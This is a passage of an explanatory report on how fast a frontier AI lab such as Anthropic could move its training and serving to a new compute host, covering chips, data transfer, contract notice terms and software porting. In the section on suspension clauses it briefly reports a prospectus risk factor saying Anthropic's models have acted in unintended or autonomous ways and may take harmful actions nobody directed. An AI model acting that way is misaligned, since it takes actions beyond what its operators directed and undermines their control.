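# How quickly a frontier AI lab could move its training and serving to a new host

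## What a lab rents from its host and what a move involves

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available capability. This takes very large numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Large companies such as Google and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centers, but younger labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on others, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. A lab's host is the company that runs the data centers and chips the lab uses. Hosts include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, specialists such as CoreWeave and, since May 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

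A host can refuse to keep supplying a lab, in whole or in part, with or without notice (a cutoff). The lab would then need other chips, software that runs on them, and copies of its models and data. How long the move takes depends on what the lab was renting and how much of it has to be replaced.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026. In an earlier confidential draft, Anthropic warned investors that computing from third parties could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

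### What a host supplies

The bottom layer is a building with electricity and cooling, known in the trade as a powered shell. It houses racks of accelerators and the ordinary processors that feed them data. A very fast internal network joins many accelerators into a cluster so they can work on one job, and a slower link connects the site to the outside. Storage holds the training data, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the checkpoints (saved copies of a training run from which it can resume). Operations staff and software replace failed parts, schedule jobs and control who may log in.

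One company can sell all of this together. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX as a single concentrated block of power, facilities, networking, operations and Nvidia chips. The building is a small part of the price. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts a powered shell at about $2 million per megawatt a year, roughly an eighth of the about $16 million charged in recent deals for capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

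The layers can also belong to different companies. Under a plan that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, it leases computing from outside partners such as Fluidstack, a data center developer and operator. The partners secure the land, power and facilities and manage the sites (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

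Besides the landlord and the operator, hosting can involve lenders and companies that lease out the equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and network equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. For the buildings, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* counts about $15.2 billion of construction loans from five companies and reports that Google offers conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

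A host that sells the whole bundle can cut a lab off entirely with one decision. Where the layers have separate owners, whoever controls the electricity or the logins can still halt work at a site the same day, but a lab that leases its chips directly might be able to move them to another building. That would be slow, because the lab would have to find a hall with enough power and truck the racks there. The owners are also not fully independent of each other, since Google designs the chips that Broadcom produces, backs the rent on some of the buildings, and competes with Anthropic in AI models.

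### Four families of chips

Most frontier work runs on four families of accelerator chips. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it trained and ran Claude on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Trainium, according to CIO Dive. By October, its prospectus also listed AMD GPUs.

Nvidia GPUs are the easiest chips to find at another host. IDC says Anthropic could have rented from CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius instead of SpaceX, though it also sees Anthropic's choice of SpaceX as a sign that the wider market could not fully meet the largest labs' needs. Google rents out Nvidia GPUs alongside its own chips, and Oracle builds large clusters from Nvidia and AMD accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*.

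TPUs and Trainium come mainly from the companies that design them, but both are becoming more widely available. For most of their history, TPUs served Google's own workloads (Data Center Frontier, *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*). In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google had begun to sell the chips as hardware. By October they were running at Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google also sells them through a joint venture with Blackstone. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in 2027, which would make it the first rival cloud to do so. Amazon is also widening the supply of Trainium, according to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026).

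The quantities of TPUs outside Google are still small. ServerNews cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic alone expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing of all kinds this year, according to two people cited in the Indian Express article. Any TPUs in Meta's data centers are there for Meta's own use. A lab that lost Google as a host in late 2026 would have few other places to rent the same chip.

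### Three kinds of move

A lab that moves can keep its chip and change its host, keep its host and change its chip, or change both.

Of these moves, one that keeps the same type of chip requires the least software work. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis in May 2026, it gained more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic already had software for Nvidia GPUs. A lab in that position still has to adapt to a different network layout, storage system and job scheduler, but it can reuse the code that does the model's arithmetic.

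A lab that switches chips at the same host, say from TPUs to Nvidia GPUs at Google, leaves its data where it is but has to port its software, which means changing it to run correctly and fast on the new chip. Switching does not help if the host cuts the lab off completely, but it can help if the host withdraws only one type of chip. It also prepares the lab to move to another host, because software already ported to Nvidia GPUs at Google will need far less work to run at CoreWeave.

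Changing chips and hosts at the same time takes the most work. A lab that ran everything on Trainium would have to do this if it lost Amazon as its host, because Amazon is the main source of Trainium. It would have to port its software to a different chip while learning the new host's systems.

Sources disagree about how much a lab gains from already using several kinds of chip. Data Center Frontier claimed in late 2025 that Anthropic could dynamically shift work across clouds and chip designs if one supplier ran short. According to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of the OpenAI–Microsoft and Anthropic–Amazon deals by the law firm BCLP, training is hard to move between providers because engineers tune the model, the training software and the compiler to the hardware together. BCLP sees the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, in serving (running a finished model to answer requests).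 Neither piece offers measurements. Both could be right if a lab can shift the jobs it has already ported but not the rest. Anthropic has built an "orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to chips across its hosts, and Forlini quotes the company as saying that this took "years of significant investment". A lab without such software could not write it in the week after a cutoff. If a lab's chips are all busy when a host leaves, the software lets it choose which work to drop but does not replace the lost computing capacity.

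### Training, serving and experiments

Whether a replacement is suitable also depends on the job. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators hold parts of one model and exchange results at every step, so the lab generally needs many chips of one kind on one fast network. A hundred small clusters in different cities are a poor substitute for one large cluster with the same total number of chips.

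Serving is easier to spread across sites than training, because each copy of a finished model runs on a small group of accelerators and answers requests without waiting for the other copies. A lab can put some copies on TPUs in one state and some on GPUs in another. Research experiments fall in between. Each may fit on a modest cluster, but a lab runs a great many, and the researchers need their data and code close by. Chip designers have begun to build for these differences. Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. A lab looking for TPUs may therefore find the version less suited to its work.

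Most of the computing Anthropic would have to replace is for research and development. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 is estimated to have gone to serving customers. With scattered capacity, Anthropic could therefore restore its products sooner than its research.

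A lab can also switch chips between serving and training. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that most chips at Project Rainier, Amazon's group of Trainium sites for Anthropic, were serving Claude in October 2025. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day. So a lab that lost one host could turn customers away at the others and use those chips for research. It would lose revenue, and the number of chips it could free this way is limited because serving customers uses the smaller share of a lab's chips overall.

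### The steps of a move

A lab must first obtain capacity at the new host. Anthropic normally buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. A lab can get computing sooner by paying more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Whether a lab could find enough capacity at short notice depends on how many chips are free at the time.

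The lab next has to copy its weights and data. The copying time is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the speed of the link in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and crosses a link of 100 gigabits a second in 160 seconds. A checkpoint is larger, at roughly 14 bytes per weight, because it also holds running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. Most of what the lab copies is data. The table uses an assumed total of 20 petabytes, which leaves room for images, video and research logs as well as text.

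| What the lab copies | Size | At 100 gigabits a second | At 1 terabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 2 terabytes | under 3 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Checkpoint of the same model | 14 terabytes | about 19 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Training and research data | 20 petabytes | about 18.5 days | about 44 hours |

These times are best cases for the assumed links. They double if the storage at either end runs at only half the link's speed. The lab would send the weights first so that serving doesn't have to wait for 20 petabytes of data to transfer.

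All of this holds only if the lab can still reach its files or keeps copies elsewhere. If the host closes the lab's account as well as cutting off its chips, the lab can't copy anything from that host, however fast the link. A lab that serves the same model at several hosts has a copy of the weights at each one, but the weights of an unreleased model, the newest checkpoint and the research data may well exist in only one place. The lab would have to repeat a day of training if it lost the last day's checkpoints, and the whole training run if it lost the only copy of a model.

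If the new host uses a different chip, the lab then ports its software. Engineers rewrite or retune the kernels, small programs that each do one of a model's heavy calculations, and adapt the code that divides a model among many chips. The amount of work depends heavily on the chip and the model. If the chip is the same, the lab can skip most of this step.

Then the lab checks the results against those from the old system. Different chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so small deviations are normal, and the engineers have to tell them from errors. For serving, they give both systems the same prompts and compare the answers. For training, they resume from a checkpoint and check whether the training loss falls as it did before. If the old system is no longer available, they need saved results from it.

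The last step is scaling up. A job that works on a hundred chips may fail on fifty thousand, where broken parts and network congestion are constant problems.

Several of these steps can overlap. Copying needs storage at the new host and a link, but no accelerators. Porting needs a few chips of the new kind, and the lab can do it long before any cutoff. Checking has to wait for both the weights and the ported software, and scaling up has to wait for the checks and for chips in quantity. As a rough rule:

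Time to first run = the longer of (getting test chips + porting) and copying, plus checking.

The time to reach full capacity is the time to the first run or the time to deliver all the chips, whichever is longer, plus the time to finish scaling up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that getting test chips takes 2 days, copying takes 2, checking takes 3, delivery of all the chips takes 180 and the final scaling up takes 14. If porting takes 5 days, the first run comes after 10 days and full capacity after 194. If porting takes 90 days, the first run slips to day 95, but full capacity still comes on day 194 because the engineers finish before the chips arrive. Porting would decide both dates only if enough chips were available immediately.

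PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency migration from Anthropic's SpaceX capacity would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, made up of redundant capacity, reconfigured pipelines and slower responses. That is about two and a half to four months of rent at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic then owed SpaceX. The estimate leaves out lost research, so it probably understates the lab's total loss.

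### First use and full capacity

The question of how long a move would take therefore has two answers, which can be far apart, as Anthropic's deals with SpaceX suggest. Anthropic agreed to take over Colossus 1 in early May 2026, paid reduced fees while capacity ramped up in May and June, and doubled some of its customers' usage limits because of the deal. But it expects to have all the capacity from its SpaceX agreements only in December, about seven months after the first agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Part of that gap arose because the two companies kept adding to the deal until October, so a fixed order would arrive sooner. Anthropic also had a willing seller with a cluster already built, however, and other hosts that kept working throughout, and a lab without these advantages could take longer.

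The first block, Colossus 1 and its first extension, came to a little over 300 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic expects to have this year. A lab that lost a host several times the size of that block might be serving Claude or its equivalent again within days, on whatever chips it could find, but still lack most of its research computing many months later.

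## What contracts and company filings say about notice and termination

A lab that knows a cutoff is coming can copy its data, port its software and order chips while its old host still runs its jobs. The contract with the host sets how much warning the lab gets. Labs rarely publish these contracts, but Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to describe the main terms of several.

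The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of October 26, whose cover warns that its contents are incomplete and may change. Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank until November 2, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and had filed *Amendment No. 3* by November 17. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft that CNA described in September to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion on November 10. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, which compares the two public versions, reports a similar rise for Microsoft. Older press accounts therefore give lower sums for the same deals.

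### The terms host by host

The table gives the November sums reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The start and end dates for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from the confidential draft.

| Host | Sum committed | Term | Who can end the deal, and on what ground | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Mostly non-cancelable, except after a serious breach that goes unrepaired | No exit by notice alone |
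| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | The same | No exit by notice alone |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, up to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft commits a material breach and leaves it unrepaired | No exit by notice alone |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Leases of about five years | Neither side, except after a default | No exit by notice alone |
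| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, for any reason, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 | 90 days, in writing |

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the termination grounds for Amazon and Google, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Infobae's summary does not specify whose breach would allow termination.

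SpaceX, the exception in the table, is the host that can leave most easily. Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is slightly more than the combined minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which come to about $2.9 billion a month when spread evenly over their terms ($1.4 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.6 billion). Anthropic's payments to the three will be uneven and may well exceed these minimums.

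Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion across all its suppliers by November 2. Roughly $213.8 billion of that, or 24 percent, falls under arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note from an investment firm. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals without fixed sums.

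Some of the conditional deals are with younger hosts that don't yet have the buildings or the money. Anthropic has committed about $41.3 billion to Lambda through 2034, including $34.9 billion under a single contract. Lambda failed to lease a site for that contract by the agreed deadline, so either company may now cancel it. Neither had given notice by November 10, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to. A deal with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that nobody has yet found, according to Patience, an industry analyst. A lab that lost a large host could not count on either contract for replacement chips, because much of the capacity does not exist yet.

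### Paying and delivering are separate promises

In most of these descriptions, "non-cancelable" covers only what Anthropic owes, not any duty of the host to keep the chips running until 2033 or 2036. Anthropic's deal with Google protects the host's income by setting a minimum spend, and if Anthropic uses less than it promised, it has to pay the difference. Its deal with Amazon has similar terms. The public accounts contain little about the other clauses, which determine whether the host must supply a given number of chips on a given date and what it owes if it fails.

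Under its deal with Microsoft, Anthropic can end its commitment only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Investors can learn from this term when Anthropic could stop paying, but labs cannot learn from it whether Microsoft could stop supplying Anthropic because of something Anthropic had done, such as breaking acceptable-use rules.

Of the deals in the table, the Broadcom leases come closest to binding both sides, since CNA describes them as non-cancelable by either party except in a default. Tenants usually default by failing to pay, which Anthropic looks unlikely to do soon, so a lessor that wanted to end the leases would have to find another kind of default. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held about $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, against $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. Its listing in November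 raised roughly $80 billion more.

Minimum payments also affect a lab that chooses to leave its host. If Anthropic moved all its work off Google's chips in 2027, it would still owe Google the minimum while paying a new host for the replacement. If Google instead withheld the chips, Anthropic would have a strong argument for not paying, and IBTimes UK notes that some of the agreements tie payment to the delivery of capacity. A lab forced out by its host would therefore probably pay only for the replacement, but it would go without the computing until the replacement was running.

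Anthropic warned investors that its computing could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", which are three different events. A host that curtails supply delivers fewer chips than the lab expected, perhaps because a building is late. A host that reprices keeps the chips on but charges more for them, which is easiest where it can threaten to leave at short notice. Only termination is a full cutoff. In the confidential draft, Anthropic also pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Such warnings are partly routine legal protection, because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue if it comes true. They show that Anthropic considers a cutoff possible but don't indicate how likely one is.

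### How the SpaceX notice clause changed

SpaceX first described its deal with Anthropic in its prospectus in May 2026. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings to trace what happened to the clause afterwards.

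On May 28, Elon Musk wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. The more literal reading of Musk's post is that notice could begin only after day 180, which would conflict with the prospectus. But if his 180 days included the notice period, the two accounts match, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. Under the prospectus terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August and taken the chips back in early November 2026.

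By October the companies had postponed the first date for giving notice and raised the deal's total from about $44–46 billion under the June terms to as much as $120.5 billion. According to Anthropic's filing, neither side can cancel during an initial period that ends in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, and the same 90-day notice period applies after that.

Estimates of the earliest possible exit differ by about a month. Cape Fear Advisors puts it in early April 2027 for the first agreement and at the end of May for the second, whereas Infobae has the end of April and the end of June. Anthropic gave only the months in which the initial periods end, so both can be right:

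| Initial period ends | Earliest exit if it ends on the first of the month | Earliest exit if it ends on the last of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | April 1 | May 1 |
| March 2027 | May 30 | June 29 |

In late November 2026, Anthropic could count on at least four more months of chips under the first agreement and six under the second. The assured time shrinks every day until the initial periods end. After that, Anthropic will have at most 90 days of assured supply from SpaceX until the contracts expire in 2029, unless the companies amend the terms again.

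SpaceX's stated reason for wanting the clause has little to do with Anthropic's conduct. When staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, asked why it had not filed the agreements, SpaceX replied on June 1 that it did not substantially depend on them. It said that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and that it could use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. SpaceX has since said that its cloud contracts typically last three years, with 90 days' notice on either side. Anthropic seems to have accepted one of SpaceX's standard terms, though Anthropic's other large hosts do not have this term.

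The short commitment may also have been expensive. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed much of its operating loss that quarter to $5 billion of costlier short-term computing. The match could be a coincidence, but if both figures describe the same spending, Anthropic was paying a premium for chips that its host could take back within months.

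Nobody had reported a notice of cancellation by mid-November. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X on November 11, the contract would not continue past mid-2027, roughly when the second agreement could first end. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026) quotes his earlier promise that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic stranded and would offer a "reasonable off-ramp". A post on X protects Anthropic much less than a longer notice period would, and the two companies could have written one into the October terms.

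### What 90 days buys a lab

Ninety days is more than enough time to copy a lab's data. Moving 20 petabytes in that time takes a steady link of only about 21 gigabits a second, a fifth of the slower link assumed earlier. The weights and checkpoints would transfer in the first hour. The lab should lose no data, provided the host keeps the account and the link open until the last day.

The notice period is probably also long enough for a lab to start running models elsewhere if the new chips are a kind it already uses, as Anthropic could with the Nvidia GPUs it rents from SpaceX. In that time, the lab could finish a training run that is nearly done, or save a checkpoint and plan where to resume.

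Ninety days is too short to buy new capacity on a large scale. Global Data Center Hub gives Anthropic's usual wait as 12 to 18 months. In the invented example from the previous section, a lab reached full capacity 194 days after it began to move. If it began on the day the notice arrived, it would keep its full capacity until day 90 and then be short for 104 days. Without notice, it would be short for all 194 days.

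The lab also keeps paying, and three months at SpaceX's full rate cost about $9.3 billion. Moving adds to that cost. PitchBook put an emergency migration at $3 billion to $5 billion when the monthly rate was $1.25 billion. If the migration cost rose in proportion to the rate, it would now be around $7 billion to $12 billion, though part of it, such as changing the software that moves data and jobs around, should rise more slowly.

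How useful the 90 days are depends on how the lab has prepared. A lab that has already copied its data and has options on other chips could use the time to move jobs, while one that starts looking for a host on the first day might use most of it on negotiations.

### Anthropic Direct: leasing the chips and the building separately

Anthropic is trying to reduce its exposure to hosts that are also its rivals. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, it leases the chips separately from the buildings that house them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It began signing purchase commitments and leases for the plan around September 30, 2026, and payments under five-year leases total $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

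*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, draws on filings by the companies on the other side of these deals. It describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus belonging to the data center owner TeraWulf, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. It also describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

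The arrangement changes who can switch the chips off, and for what reason. At Google or Amazon, one company owns the chips, runs the site, controls the accounts and sells a competing model. Under Anthropic Direct, it takes several companies to do the same jobs:

- The leasing company owns the chips. Its lenders want the rent, and it has no model of its own to promote. It would normally have a claim to the equipment only after a default.
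- The landlord and the site operator can still cut the power, whatever the lease allows, but would be giving up a tenant whose rent runs for as long as 20 years.
- Anthropic itself, or a contractor it chooses, can run the software that schedules jobs and admits users. A host therefore can't lock it out by closing an account.

A cutoff at one of these sites would more likely come from a dispute over money or a bankruptcy than from a rival's strategy. It would also affect fewer chips if Anthropic spreads them over several landlords. But more companies can now stop a site by failing to do their part, and specialist data center firms are financially weaker than Google. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15 percent in November 2026, according to Patience, which means lenders saw a considerable risk of not being repaid.

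A lab that leases TPUs still needs Google's software updates and spare parts to keep them working well. TPUs are also harder for the leasing company to lease to another customer than Nvidia GPUs, according to an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA quoted by UA.News. The leasing company would probably be slower to take the chips back because few other customers could use them. UA.News also reports that Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

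Deliveries under the $63 billion Broadcom financing and at the Kentucky campus are due to start in 2027, so neither will help much before then. Until then, Anthropic depends mainly on hosts that supply the chips and the building together.

### Suspension clauses and the right to switch

A host can stop a lab's work without ending the contract, because cloud companies usually reserve a right to suspend service. Under the 2025 version of the standard AWS Customer Agreement, Amazon can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers' systems or could expose Amazon to liability. It can also suspend a customer that breaches the agreement or fails to pay. Amazon can terminate the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days after termination, and the customer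 can retrieve the data once it has paid its bills.

Large customers negotiate their own terms, and a ten-year commitment of $110 billion would make little sense if Amazon could end it on 30 days' notice. The right to suspend service is more likely to remain in a negotiated contract, because a cloud company needs some way to stop an attack from inside its own network. The security grounds for suspending an AI lab are unusually broad. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the prospectus's first risk factor is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or autonomous ways and may again take harmful actions that nobody directed. A host could suspend the lab the same day over such an incident, either in good faith or as a pretext, and the lab would find it hard to prove quickly which it was.

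OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic. The best-known terms come from CoreWeave's prospectus of March 2025, which described a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave called its committed contracts "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for reserved chips even if it doesn't use them. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft also said it was giving up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to have a replacement host ready. As with Anthropic, the published sums don't show when a host may stop providing service, only what the lab owes.

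The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers some rights that do not depend on bargaining. A provider may not demand more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. It must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the switch and give the customer at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including for moving the data out.

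These rules would help a frontier lab only a little. They cover customers in the EU, while the largest clusters and the labs that rent them are mostly in the United States. They give the customer a right to leave, but they don't oblige a host to keep supplying a customer that wants to stay, or ensure that a new host has the chips. The Act also relaxes several duties for services whose main features the provider has custom-built for one customer and does not sell broadly. These include the ban on switching charges and the requirement to help the customer reach equivalent functions at the new provider. A cluster designed for a single lab could well qualify for this exception.

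### Hidden terms, courts and a host in breach

The clauses that would matter most in a cutoff are largely not public. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file its agreements with Anthropic, so outsiders have only summaries. A deal between CoreWeave and Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Companies that do file a contract can redact sensitive passages. Outsiders therefore seldom learn how long each side has to fix a breach, whether the host may suspend service before a dispute is resolved, or how much the host would owe for stopping service without cause.

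A lab could ask a court for an injunction ordering the host to keep the chips running during the contract dispute. American courts usually award money for a broken contract and order a party to perform only when money would not make up for the loss. In a shortage the lab would have a fair case, because it could not immediately buy the same computing elsewhere. As evidence of the shortage, it could quote SpaceX, which told the SEC that it could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". The host would reply that the lab has other suppliers and that a judge is poorly placed to supervise a data center. An emergency order can take days or weeks, during which the chips may stay off. If SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice, the lab would have no breach of contract to sue over.

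We also cannot tell from a contract what a host would do if it were willing to break it. The host would weigh what it stood to gain against the damages it would have to pay, which standard cloud terms often limit to the previous 12 months' fees. SpaceX's agreements may not contain such a limit. If they do, the limit after a year at the full rate would be about $37 billion, however much research the lab had lost.

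## Experiments in moving model software between chips

Ninety days' notice helps a lab little if the new host uses different chips and the software for them takes a year to write. Published ports have required widely varying amounts of work. A coding agent moved small research projects from Nvidia GPUs to a Google TPU in about two hours each, and engineers moved a larger training recipe in about a week. Apple, however, has worked since 2021 on software that trains large models on GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

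Model software has several layers. Engineers write the model in a framework, which is a library of ready-made operations such as multiplying two matrices. A compiler translates those operations into instructions for a particular chip. Where the compiler's output is too slow, engineers write kernels in a language that gives them more control over the hardware. Other code passes results between chips.

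| Layer | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, or PyTorch through an adapter | PyTorch or JAX, through Amazon's Neuron software |
| Compiler | TorchInductor for PyTorch, XLA for JAX | XLA | Neuron |
| Kernel language | CUDA, Triton, Pallas | Pallas | NKI |
| Communication between chips | Nvidia's NCCL library | Code that XLA generates | Neuron's own library |

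The model's mathematics and the values of its weights carry over to any chip, though the new software may need the weights in a different file layout. Of the layers in the table, framework code carries over best and kernels worst.

### Frameworks and compilers

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. JAX first records a whole training step as a graph of operations, which XLA then compiles into one program for the chip. A lab that writes its models in JAX can keep most of that code when it moves between GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. A PyTorch lab moving to TPUs can translate its code into JAX, or keep PyTorch and add an adapter.

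*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes translating a fine-tuning recipe into JAX to move it from two Nvidia H100 GPUs to four TPU v5p chips. The team estimated that the work takes roughly a week. The recipe trains Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

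The engineers spent the week on code around the model rather than on its mathematics. They had to tell JAX how to arrange the chips and which chip holds which part of each weight array. The tool that adds the LoRA matrices gave those matrices the same layout as the original weights, which have more dimensions, so JAX rejected the layout until the team wrote a correction. They rebuilt the data pipeline because the new software did not mark which part of each text the model was supposed to learn. They also wrote a converter for the finished weights, because the JAX version stores two sets of attention weights in one array and the usual format stores them separately.

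The run on four TPUs took 3.34 hours and cost $56, while the run on two GPUs took 5.39 hours and cost $119. The team chose these numbers of chips because the machines cost about the same to rent. The training also differed slightly. The GPU version calculated its error over the whole text, while the TPU version used only the answer, which made up about 15 percent of the tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes). The TPU version also left out a limit on the size of each update that the GPU software applies by default.

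The TPU-trained model succeeded in 64 percent of its attempts at a set of Verilog problems, compared with 70 percent for the GPU-trained model. Kishnani and colleagues attribute the gap to chance in one part of the paper and to the different training objective in another. A gap of this size may be acceptable for a quick fine-tune, but a lab resuming a half-finished frontier run on new chips would need a much closer match.

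Keeping PyTorch may be quicker. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, an adapter that lets PyTorch run directly on TPUs. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) compares it with the older adapter, PyTorch/XLA, on a single TPU v5e chip. A coding agent ported a program that fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The agent wrote 28 lines of executable code for TorchTPU and 68 for PyTorch/XLA. Training took 1.98 hours with TorchTPU, 2.44 with PyTorch/XLA and 3.68 on an Nvidia L4 GPU. The model's accuracy was 81.23 percent with TorchTPU and 81.39 percent on the GPU. One small model on one chip is limited evidence, but a PyTorch lab may soon be able to skip much of the translation that took the Gemma team a week.

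The compiler can make a program slow even when the framework code is correct. XLA compiles a program for arrays of fixed sizes, so a new size, such as a longer batch of text, makes it compile again. The first training step of the Gemma recipe needed three to eight minutes of compilation. If the sizes keep changing, the program may spend most of its time compiling. Sun and colleagues traced 13 failed attempts in seven projects to repeated compilation and related delays, which could make steps tens of times slower. Engineers can fix repeated compilation by padding the data to a few standard sizes, but they have to notice it first, and none of the 13 failed attempts produced an error message.

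### Kernels

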